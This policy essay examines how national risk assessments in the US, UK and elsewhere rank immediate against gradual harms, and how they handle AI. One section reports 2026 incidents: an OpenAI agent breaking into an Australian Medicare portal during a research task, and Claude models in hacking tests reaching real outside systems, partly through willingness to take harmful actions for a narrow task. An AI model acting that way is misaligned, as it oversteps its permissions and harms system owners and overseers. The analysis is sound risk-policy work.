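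The most convincing example of horizon scanning changing priorities comes from the Food Standards Agency. It invited 300 people from government, universities, industry and charities to answer repeated rounds of questions about how Britain's food system might change in ten years. The agency used the answers to focus its research programme for the next two years. The answers probably had this effect because the agency had asked the questions itself and controlled the research programme.

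The Canadian government told parliament that it had not yet held a lessons-learned exercise on the 2024 ranking. The project took only three analysts about 11 months and roughly $10,700 in outside costs, so it wouldn't have needed to change much to be worthwhile. The federal catalogue describes Policy Horizons Canada's report as annual but lists only the 2024 issue. The Western Standard reported that cabinet had raised the unit's yearly budget by 6% to $3.8 million, without explanation. Somebody in the government evidently values the unit, but the increase doesn't show whether any other budgets changed.

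Critics also object that scans don't make anyone responsible for acting. A risk on the British register has a lead department, while Policy Horizons Canada leaves its readers to work out who should prepare for each disruption. Ministers also have no deadline for deciding what to do about a disruption expected in 2030.

GO-Science deals with this partly through the subjects it chooses. For its larger studies, described in *Foresight projects*, it asks whether the work could inform an identifiable policy outcome and whether a government strategy is on the way. This gives each project an audience and a deadline, but it favours subjects on which the government already intends to act. A study of weakening courts, for example, would probably not be chosen if the responsible ministry saw no problem.

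## Why do immediate harms usually come first, and when is that right?

Intelligence agencies choose their subjects much as horizon-scanning offices do, by finding out what their governments want to know. Presidents and ministers mostly ask about dangers they may face while in office, which is much of the reason immediate harms get priority. Other causes contribute, and some of the reasons for this priority are good.

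### How agencies get their questions

American intelligence agencies work from a list called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which President George W. Bush ordered in February 2003. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* describes it as perhaps the most important administrative tool for running the agencies. The framework uses a matrix that links each intelligence issue to particular countries or organisations, according to the National Security Agency staff newsletter *NIPF--What Is It and What Does It MEAN for Intelligence Community Priorities?* (2003).

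*National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a January 2021 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes the current procedure for setting US intelligence priorities. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier. Cabinet members and agency heads propose other priorities, a senior expert on each topic settles competing requests, and the Director approves the result. Agencies label their collection requirements and research programmes with the framework's codes, and budget planners take the priorities into account.

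The directive covers both enduring and emerging issues, but the procedure slightly favours emerging ones. The Director can add an emerging issue at any time, whereas a danger that has been growing for ten years has to wait for a routine review or for a president to take an interest. The Director also reports to the president every year on how well the agencies have responded to the priorities, but nobody has to report on the dangers that the priorities left out. The matrix suits dangers that come from a particular place, so an official can easily find a cell for the Chinese navy, but it is hard to see where a loss of trust in American courts would go.

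In Britain, ministers on the National Security Council endorse strategies, each with a senior official in charge. These feed into Intelligence Outcomes Prioritisation, which formally sets the tasks of the foreign intelligence service, SIS, and the signals agency, GCHQ. *International Partnerships* (2023), a report by the parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, calls the arrangement "a rather elaborate system of bureaucracy". The process doesn't apply to MI5, which works mainly within Britain, or to military intelligence.

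An earlier British system looked further ahead than the American threat assessment. The Independent Surveillance Review described priorities covering the next three years, with a yearly review and a temporary "watch" for surprises such as the Arab Spring. The longer outlook seems to have made little difference. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2023) complained that short-term or acute threats had dominated the government's attention while China planned for the long term. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) repeated this concern and was still not convinced that the government had worked out how to treat China as both a trading partner and a threat.

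British officials have also tried to make time for distant questions. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a website where civil servants, intelligence staff and academics make anonymous forecasts, some of them about subjects that get less attention because of the current crisis.

### What the 2026 assessment put first and left out

The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 covers what ODNI considers the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the following year. It begins at home, with drug traffickers, criminal gangs and migration, then covers terrorism, missiles and the Arctic before turning to technology, cyberattacks and the rest of the world. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, explained in an opening statement prepared for a Senate hearing on 18 March that this order followed the structure of the president's National Security Strategy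 (ODNI, 2026).

This order is quite different from the British one, which has a pandemic in the top corner of its risk matrix. The American assessment has one sentence on natural disease outbreaks, in its pages on Africa.

The annual intelligence assessment does not cover foreign threats to American elections, for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). At the hearing, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Gabbard whether she meant that there was no foreign threat to that year's midterm elections. She replied that the agencies remained focused on any intelligence that showed a potential threat, but did not explain the omission. Warner also complained that the agencies had not responded to the committee's requests for briefings on the subject.

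Climate change is missing too, at least by name. ODNI expects extreme weather to keep driving migration by damaging poor countries' economies, and it notes, without saying why, that Arctic shipping lanes are becoming more accessible. The subject was already absent from the 2025 edition, as Senator Angus King pointed out at that year's hearing. Gabbard answered that the agencies had concentrated on the most direct threats.

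### Which cause explains which gap

The one-year window gives officials a reason to leave out slow dangers, but it doesn't fully explain their choices, because they apply it unevenly. The midterm elections were under eight months away, well inside the window. ODNI also covered much slower matters, projecting that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from over 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035 and discussing how waves of retirement would strain European pension systems.

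The president's demands explain the order of the assessment well, since Gabbard said the agencies had followed them. A president's demands can also draw attention to slow dangers. A week after taking office in 2021, President Biden ordered an intelligence estimate on climate change, which the agencies published that October. The subject disappeared under his successor, even though climate change had not eased.

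Political pressure is hard to distinguish from policymakers' ordinary requests for intelligence. An elected president is entitled to ask for more about drugs and less about the climate, but leaving out a threat because the findings might embarrass him would be different. There is no proof that this happened with elections. The circumstances invite suspicion, though, because Gabbard had attended an FBI raid on a Georgia election office at the centre of President Trump's false claims about the 2020 vote. She said she had only observed it.

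According to Nextgov, Gabbard's written statement for the same hearing said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its nuclear enrichment after American bombing in 2025. This weakened one of the arguments for the war that had just begun. She did not read that passage aloud. When Warner accused her of omitting the parts that contradicted the president, she said that time had been running long. Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat, and she answered that only the president could decide what was imminent. Her answer was surprising because her office had just chosen which threats to cover partly by how soon they might arrive.

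Fear of blame probably matters as well, though it is harder to document. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, after an independent commission described how the agencies failed to stop the attacks of 11 September 2001. Anyone in the job knows how badly a missed attack can damage an agency. Failing to notice a slow decline rarely does the same damage, because nobody can name the day the agencies missed it. Seven confirmed directors served between 2005 and early 2025, averaging under three years each, so a harm that takes ten years to develop will usually arrive under a later director.

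Legal limits are a good reason not to expect the assessment to cover the decline of American courts or Congress. The law that created the CIA gives it no internal security functions. A presidential order also forbids the foreign intelligence agencies from collecting intelligence inside the United States to learn about Americans' domestic activities. Neither rule prevents an agency from studying what Russia or China does to an American election, so the law cannot explain why the assessment leaves that out.

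The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, has a wider remit than the CIA. Its governing statute requires it to investigate people and organisations that it seriously suspects of endangering the democratic legal order, including at home. In 2023 it published a study of anti-institutional extremism, the belief that an evil elite controls the government, the courts and the media, and warned that it could do long-term damage to that order. The CIA could not lawfully have done the same research on Americans.

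The Dutch statute requires a suspect, and MI5's duties include protecting parliamentary democracy from actions intended to undermine it. Both services could investigate a group that set out to wreck the courts, but they have no obvious mandate to investigate the same damage caused by neglect.

### How opioids reached the top

Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, are a slow harm that did reach the top of the American list. Overdose deaths began to climb in the late 1990s, when American doctors were prescribing more painkillers from American companies. Illicit fentanyl spread from about 2013, and deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 3,000 that year to more than 70,000 a year in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

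The assessments did not follow this curve. From 2021 to 2024, each edition opened with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and covered drug trafficking much later, alongside other cross-border problems. Drug traffickers moved to the front in March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, and were still there a year later. By then deaths were falling. ODNI counts more than 38,000 in the twelve months to September 2025, nearly 30% fewer than before, which implies about 54,000 in the previous twelve. The harm had been obvious for years, but it reached the front of the assessments only after its worst period had passed, when a new president had made it a priority.

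The high rank of synthetic opioids is defensible, even if it came late. They kill 38,000 Americans a year, or about 104 a day. The New Orleans attack on New Year's Day 2025, which ODNI describes in its pages on terrorism, killed 15 people, about as many as synthetic opioids kill in three and a half hours.

Opioids drew attention more easily than most slow harms do. Health officials publish a death count that everyone understands, while no comparable figure exists for the independence of a court. There are also foreigners to blame, and ODNI's pages concern Mexican cartels, Colombian armed groups and chemical suppliers in China and India. Addiction treatment may matter as much as supply, but it isn't a subject for intelligence agencies. The agencies also had little to investigate when the main culprits were American drug companies.

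ODNI's assessment also describes the spread of Islamist ideology as a fundamental threat to freedom and to the principles underlying Western civilisation. Although the assessment covers the coming year, it includes this slow danger to political institutions because the agencies could link it to foreign organisations.

### How far ahead analysts can see

The strongest reason to put near dangers first is that forecasts of distant ones are less reliable. The near-term record is good. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined forecasts by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in internal versions of their reports, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts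 then checked what had happened.

Mandel and Barnes found that 94% of 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 gave the actual outcome a better than even chance. Predicting that rare events would not happen doesn't fully explain this, because the published figures imply that always betting on the more common outcome would have been right only about 60% of the time. But some forecasts predicted that nothing would change, so someone who always expected the status quo might have beaten 60%. Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous.

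The analysts' main fault was that they were too cautious. Their forecasts would have been more accurate if, for instance, they had replaced every 90% probability with 100%. They were most cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policy, which is consistent with a fear of blame. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, drew on 3,622 forecasts and again found them accurate but underconfident.

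Mandel and Barnes found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts for the next six months and those for six months to about a year. This supports making assessments a year ahead, but it doesn't show how well the same analysts would forecast over ten years. Few studies test forecasts that far ahead, partly because old forecasts are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found.

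In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers once the 25 years were up, using the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

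| | Nuclear status | National borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Specialists' average error | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average error | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Added error per year of distance | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked, and accuracy fell two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Specialists were better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Even so, both groups did better on borders than a rule that applied the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in 1997, to every country. Part of the added error in longer forecasts is unavoidable, because more countries change in 25 years than in five.

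This is modest evidence. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, most of whom spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. Their scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round small risks to 0 or 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. They also judged discrete changes rather than gradual decline. No one has tested whether the future of a court system is more like nuclear proliferation, where expertise helped, or more like borders, where it didn't.

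The defence therefore has some force against predictions, but not against measurements of harm that has already happened. Nobody needed a forecast to see that opioids were killing tens of thousands of Americans in 2017. A government can also measure whether its courts are getting weaker, and the measurement is no less reliable because the harm is slow. Officials need a forecast only to estimate how far the decline will go.

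Short assessment periods can also hide a danger even when analysts estimate its probability correctly. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which makes the chance of war over a century about 63%. An annual assessment would report 1% every time, and readers tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up.

### What secret collection can add

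Another argument for putting immediate harms first is that spies have little to contribute on slow trends. This is convincing when the trend is a decline in the courts, which is mostly a matter of public record.

The case for putting immediate harms first is much less convincing for China. The head of MI5 told the Intelligence and Security Committee that China's rise was the central intelligence challenge of the next decade. Much of that challenge is slow and hidden, such as the recruitment of sources in universities and companies. Opioids are somewhere in between, because intelligence officers can trace a cartel's suppliers but can't do much about the demand for its drugs.

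The argument also applies more to collecting intelligence than to assessing threats. ODNI took its death counts from a public health agency, its figure of 61 armed conflicts from a research institute in Oslo, and part of its account of European politics from opinion polls. If analysts can use public data on immigration in Europe, the lack of secrets about climate change is a poor reason to leave it out.

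### When calling something a threat makes it worse

A more troubling objection is that governments can damage democracy by treating social problems as security threats. In the 1990s the political scientist Ole Wæver named this securitisation. A leader declares that an issue threatens the survival of the state or society, and if enough people accept this, the leader can take emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Wæver generally preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics, where opponents can argue about them.

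Opioids show the risk of labelling a harm a security threat. From September 2025, American forces attacked boats that the government accused of smuggling drugs, killing dozens of people whom the coastguard might otherwise have arrested. Yet ODNI judges that most illicit drugs probably still enter through official border crossings, often hidden in cars and lorries. The government used the label to help justify force, but did not direct that force at the main route.

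When the supposed threat is domestic, the harm to democracy can be more direct. In 1967 President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. The CIA found no significant evidence that they were, but its search, Operation CHAOS, continued until 1974 and produced files on about 7,200 American citizens. The scandal that followed did much to bring about the legal limits on monitoring domestic politics. An agency that looked for decline in Congress or the press would have to study politicians and journalists and report its findings to the government in power.

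Some people would still welcome a broader remit for intelligence agencies. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists asked whether national security should extend to the pandemic, climate change and the spread of obviously false beliefs, and suggested that agencies publish open-source reports to inform the public. Reports on the climate would do little harm. But if a secret service told citizens which political beliefs were false, it could easily lose the trust of half the country, even if its facts were right.

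This objection is a strong reason not to make intelligence agencies responsible for domestic erosion, but a much weaker reason to leave erosion out of risk rankings. Auditors, statisticians and parliamentary committees can measure the condition of the courts without informants or intercepts, and they can publish their evidence for others to dispute. The objection also applies to some immediate threats. Terrorism is a real danger, but governments have used it to justify a lot of surveillance that they later had to curtail.

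### When the urgent danger should win

An acute danger should come first when the chance to prevent it is about to disappear and the slow problem will be about as easy to deal with afterwards. A service that hears of a bomb planned for Friday should drop nearly everything else, because a study of judicial vacancies will be just as useful on Monday. Priority should depend on how much harm a delay would do. A danger that will do no harm for ten years can usually wait a month, but delay can do a lot of harm when a slow problem is already killing people. If a programme could cut synthetic opioid deaths by 1%, each month's delay would mean about 32 more deaths.

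The case for postponing work on slow threats gets weaker each time officials use it. A service that did so for every serious tip about an attack could be right each time and still end up years behind. Some slow processes also have deadlines that few people treat as urgent. If a government is about to appoint judges who will serve for decades, the months before the appointments matter far more than the years after.

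Even a minister who cares only about acute dangers has a reason to fund long-term intelligence work. SIS told the Intelligence and Security Committee that opening an overseas station takes a long time and a heavy investment in security. Foreign partners also notice when British officers leave and then want to come back, and the service's chief did not want to move in and out "like some sort of a concertina". If SIS sent its officers to each year's crisis, it would have few sources in place when the next one began somewhere else.

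## Which sudden harms from AI do the methods misjudge?

National risk rankings favor sudden dangers, yet officials seldom write up the sudden harms from AI as events. Instead, they treat AI as a field of international competition or as a long trend that makes other dangers worse. That works tolerably well for an attacker who uses AI to do familiar things faster, but much less well for an AI system that causes damage without any attack.

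### Where AI appears in the documents

AI has its own heading in the 2026 US threat assessment, before the pages on weapons and cyberattacks. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three editions and finds AI far more prominent than before.

Most of the extra space goes to competition. ODNI writes that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage and that China aims to take the lead by 2030. It says briefly that humans must keep control of the machines and of how people use them, and that military and intelligence uses need careful engineering before anyone deploys them widely. ODNI gives no scenario, probability or indicator for either point, so a reader could not use them to judge whether control is getting harder.

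ODNI also treats AI and cyberattacks separately. It says that AI could influence attack and defence in cyberspace, but it doesn't mention AI in its pages on cyberattacks, which cover China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs. Yet at the Senate hearing on the day of publication, according to Defense One, Tulsi Gabbard described an extortion campaign from the previous August in which the attackers used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and emergency services.

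British officials make the connection that ODNI leaves out. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 register explains that AI makes cyberattacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The Cabinet Office cited AI's progress as a reason for adding entries on attacks against data centres, water companies and the police. AI itself stays on the list of chronic risks, and none of the new entries officials described in July concerns an AI system acting without an attacker behind it.

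In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would. He replied that officials choose the scenarios most useful for emergency planning, that AI already counted as a chronic risk, and that the science department's own AI risk register covered loss of control. Eight days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told another questioner that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress" (both answers are on Parallel Parliament).

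The British arrangement makes sense as long as the main register covers every sudden harm that AI could cause. A bioweapon that a terrorist designs with AI falls under the entries on biological attacks, and AI-written ransomware falls under cyberattack. The exception is loss of control, which has no entry even though it could easily meet the definition of an acute risk, for instance if an agent spread through company networks for a week before engineers shut it down. The science department can compare that scenario with other AI risks, but planners who use the main register can't compare it with risks such as flooding.

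By October, three months after the register was published, the government was treating AI agents as a matter for emergency planners after all. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said officials were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. They also said they would consider loss of control when strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

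Other assessments divide the subject similarly. The Dutch cybersecurity assessment also treats AI as worsening an existing threat. The World Economic Forum, which surveys experts and business leaders worldwide, discusses AI's own development as a long-term risk.

### Two events without a category

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. It was working on a request to research medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

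OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said no personal information was believed to have leaked. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been breached.

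The second case is a group of four incidents that Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its Claude models were taking tests of their hacking ability with their usual safeguards switched off. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to real outsiders.

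A British official classifying these events would first have to decide whether they were malicious, because that determines the method and the assessment window. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted to break into Medicare, so there is no attacker's intent to weigh. Accidents in the register look more like the faulty software update of July 2024, which took down computers around the world and inspired the new entry on digital failure. But in the Medicare case, an agent got into the portal while pursuing an ordinary research task, and the portal itself didn't fail.

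In the Anthropic cases, people intended a cyberattack on invented targets, but a mistake turned it into an attack on real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Planners would concentrate on the configuration mistake if officials filed the incidents as accidents, or look for hostile states and criminals if they were filed as cyberattacks. Either way, planners would have little reason to study how the models behaved.

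Both events would rightly score very low for harm, since no service went down and no injuries have been reported. They also fall short of loss of control in the full sense, because neither company describes trying and failing to stop a system. A warning analyst would still record them in a chronology as indications that AI agents sometimes break into systems when nobody wanted them to. A likelihood-impact matrix has no place for such evidence unless the danger is already listed.

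Australia has tended to treat such events as a cybersecurity matter. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence, issued a sensible notice to businesses and government. It concerned an earlier case in which OpenAI models taking a hacking test had got into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. By then an OpenAI agent had already been inside the Medicare portal, but the Australian government did not learn of this for another seven weeks.

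### How much does a clean record prove?

Assessors normally begin with how often something has happened. No AI agent has yet caused a national emergency, but AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years. Three years without an emergency, for example, would be weak evidence that the likelihood is low, even if the danger had been constant throughout.

| True chance of a disaster over two years | British likelihood class | Chance of three years without one |
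|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | boundary of 2 and 3 | 98.5% |
| 5% | boundary of 3 and 4 | 93% |
| 25% | boundary of 4 and 5 | 65% |
| 50% | 5 | 35% |

A clean record is likely in almost every row. Even for a danger at the lower edge of the top class, three quiet years would be more likely than not. The record is evidence against the highest figures, but it isn't enough to distinguish a danger in the first class from one in the fourth.

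Near misses contain more information but are awkward to use. Anthropic first found three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found four, or one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower. The better estimate for next year depends mainly on how often agents will have internet access. Useful agents generally need it, which favors the higher rate, but that rate is probably too high for an agent that books travel because the 141,000 transcripts came from hacking tests.

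Even the low rate of one in 120 million is not very reassuring given how often companies now run agents, since a billion runs would produce about eight incidents. An official could therefore put minor break-ins by AI agents in the top likelihood class with some confidence. But nobody has data on how many minor break-ins happen for each serious one.

The lack of past cases is not a strong reason to leave loss of control out of the register, because the register already includes other dangers with little or no record. Officials use evidence from related events to score a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, a nuclear miscalculation between other countries and a total failure of the national power grid. Earlier pandemics inform the first estimate, and the large 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal informed the power scenario. Near misses involving AI agents could provide similar evidence if companies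 reported them, and the British government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report them. Officials would still have to devise a way to account for intent, perhaps by measuring how often an agent takes forbidden steps when those steps would help with its task.

### The extremes that planners leave out

A reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out highly unlikely extremes, but disagreement about AI is mostly about the extremes. The new British entry on an attack against data centres shows how severe a scenario planners include. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it involves one or more sites, up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. Recovery takes days or weeks, although restoring the information could take years. In the entry on water, an attacker disables the systems of a single company.

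The chance that attacks on many companies all succeed at once depends on whether the attacks are independent. Suppose ten water companies each face a 10% chance of a successful attack within two years. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is one in ten billion, which is small enough for planners to ignore. But if all ten companies use the same control software and one undiscovered flaw is enough to get in, that chance could be close to 10%. An attacker would still need enough skilled people to exploit the flaw ten times before anybody fixed it, and AI reduces that need.

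Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described the change in similar terms in November. He said the danger comes from old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit "at a scale that was once unimaginable", not from new kinds of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If he is right, some scenarios that planners reasonably dismissed a few years ago have become plausible, even though each attack looks the same as before.

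Leaving out an extreme scenario can also remove most of the expected harm. A 10% chance of 200 deaths has an expected toll of 20. A loss of control that killed a million people would have the same expected toll if its chance were one in 50,000. An official who leaves it out as negligible is therefore assuming that its chance is much lower than that, and no one has evidence to support so precise an assumption.

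The same arithmetic can also be used against the people who worry most, because anybody can make an imagined catastrophe dominate a ranking by making it large enough. A register that allowed this would soon contain little else. The government defends the reasonable worst case on the grounds that it identifies capabilities useful in many emergencies, and this argument has some force here. Backup generators and paper records help after any severe cyberattack, whatever caused it, but a fire service or local council may be able to do little about an AI system that nobody can stop.

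For that scenario, most of the useful work is testing models and deciding whether to release them, which happens earlier. Britain does some of this outside the register. Its AI Security Institute was evaluating the newest models in October, and Narayan told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control the risks. The missing entry is therefore less serious than a missing entry for floods would be. It would matter more if ministers used the register to decide how much funding the institute should get.

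### Five small increases

AI's contribution to other dangers is easy to overlook because officials record it under each danger separately. The UK Government's entry on AI as a chronic risk has a diagram linking AI to several kinds of attack and to organised crime, fraud and disinformation. Officials do not estimate the combined effect of these links anywhere.

Suppose five kinds of attack each have a 6% chance of happening over two years, and AI raises each chance by half, to 9%. All five stay in the 5–25% class, so their positions on the grid don't change. But if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one happening rises from 27% to 38%. AI adds 11 percentage points, and a separate entry with an 11% likelihood would be in the second-highest class.

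There are still good reasons to file it the British way. The people responsible for water know more about pumps than AI specialists do. AI's role in an attack also needn't have its own entry, just as hardly anyone would ask for one on electricity's contribution to crime. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it highly likely that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals.

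A total would also have to subtract the harm that AI prevents. The Cabinet Office says two government pilots of AI for cyber defence helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in public systems. If defenders gain as much as attackers do, the 9% in the example might fall back to 6% or lower. The balance could easily differ between a bank, which can patch its software overnight, and a water company with twenty-year-old control systems.

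The present list helps ministers choose how to protect particular targets, but it gives them no way to value a measure that makes every attack slightly less likely. That is the strongest reason to add up the contributions. Suppose a rule on releasing AI models would remove a third of AI's effect in the example and cut each of the five chances from 9% to 8%. No department would push very hard for a reduction of one percentage point. But the chance of at least one attack would fall from 38% to 34%, which might well be worth more than a new pumping station.

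### Faster than the next edition

Even the two-year window for malicious risks looks long beside recent warnings about AI. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In November the NCSC said in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. At the beginning of December, less than five months after the register was published, the agency said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models was changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

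The chronic assessment has a longer wait, as its next edition may not appear until 2029. Officials wrote in July 2025 that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months. At that rate, it would grow at least four-thousandfold in four years. That rate is unlikely to last, but even doubling every eight months would mean a 64-fold increase. More computing power doesn't make a system proportionally more dangerous, but growth on this scale makes it unlikely that an entry from 2025 will still describe the systems of 2029.

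Forecasters disagree widely about how much will change in that time. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it substantially. Its members put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If they are right, the change will come well inside the current register's two-year window.

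The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They think capability matters less than how quickly organisations can adopt it safely, and that safe adoption is usually slow. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, since a model could become extremely capable in 2027 and take twenty years to change how hospitals work. But attackers such as criminal gangs can use a model without going through a procurement process, and the incidents of 2026 happened while companies were still testing their systems.

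When people complain that reviews are slow, officials can fairly reply that they revise the classified assessment much more often than the public register. People who see the classified version may have much more current information, but local planners and businesses have only the register.

Faster reviews would help less than one might hope, because the evidence arrives late. When the register came out on 14 July, the Medicare breach was almost four weeks old and the earliest of the four Anthropic incidents had happened in January, but neither was public. Anthropic didn't find the January case until August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Even weekly revisions would not have changed what the register said about AI agents.

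### The deepfakes of 2024

Assessors can also overrate a sudden harm from AI. The clearest case so far is the deepfake, a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. Officials worried that deepfakes would disrupt the many national elections held in 2024. According to Defense One, Brett Holmgren, who then led the State Department's intelligence bureau, told senators that generative AI would make it easier for states and groups with few resources to interfere in elections. The World Economic Forum's survey that year ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

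AI fakes circulated during the 2024 elections but had much less effect than people had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 that spread widely during the British general election in July, and 11 in the European and French elections together. They found no evidence that AI had changed a result. They reached a similar conclusion about the American election that November, but warned that they had too little data to be sure.

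That warning matters because a small effect would be almost impossible to detect. Polls are often wrong by two or three points, so comparing them with results would not reveal a fake that moved one voter in a hundred. The findings do rule out the dramatic case, in which one convincing video decides a national vote. Public warnings may also have helped prevent some harm, since broadcasters and election officials had prepared for fakes and could deny them quickly.

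Later evidence is mixed. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. This was close to the textbook scenario, in which a false story comes out too late to correct. Connolly denounced it and won with 63% of the vote. Her lead was large enough to survive a fairly effective fake, so the case is weak evidence about close elections.

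Experiments with chatbots are more worrying. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), people talked to an AI model that argued for a candidate in that year's Canadian or Polish election. A single conversation moved opponents of that candidate by around ten points on average. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a real campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Still, the result suggests that forecasters in 2024 may have been worrying about the wrong use of AI.

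Part of the error came from scoring two claims as one. Officials were right that AI fakes would circulate during the campaign, and that claim deserved a likelihood close to 100%. The claim that the fakes would change the result deserved a very low likelihood. A single entry on AI and elections can lead readers to combine the likelihood of an attempt with the impact of a successful one. The broad British entry on democratic interference could easily have the same effect.

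Misinformation and disinformation have dropped only slightly in the rankings and were still second among short-term risks in the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, according to HSToday's *World Economic Forum Warns of Rising Global Fragmentation and Economic Conflict*. ODNI, by contrast, left AI's role in elections and disinformation out of its 2026 assessment altogether. Findings like the Turing Institute's could have justified a lower rating, but ODNI cited no such findings.

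Forecasts of AI-powered cyberattacks could turn out to be exaggerated in the same way. Martin reports that five months after the Five Eyes warned that change was months away, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit weaknesses at a rate that matched the surge in discoveries. That is too soon to call the warning wrong. The NCSC's claim about critical infrastructure is easier to test, because it has a deadline of November 2028.

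## Which gradual harms from AI do the methods miss?

The AI incidents of 2026 were hard to classify, but each happened on a particular date, and somebody could have prevented it by fixing a configuration or restraining a model. Researchers also expect AI to cause harm that builds up over years, with no obvious person to blame, while the systems work as intended and their buyers have good reasons for choosing them. National risk assessments already struggle with courts that decline in this way. AI adds a further difficulty, because purchases that weaken an institution may also improve its service.

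### Harm without an accident or a culprit

Analysts commonly divide the risks of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out harm that comes from the situation in which people build and use AI. Denying a criminal access to a system may prevent a crime, and a more careful engineer may prevent a crash, but some dangers would stay about as large whatever any one person did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call these dangers structural and compare them to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

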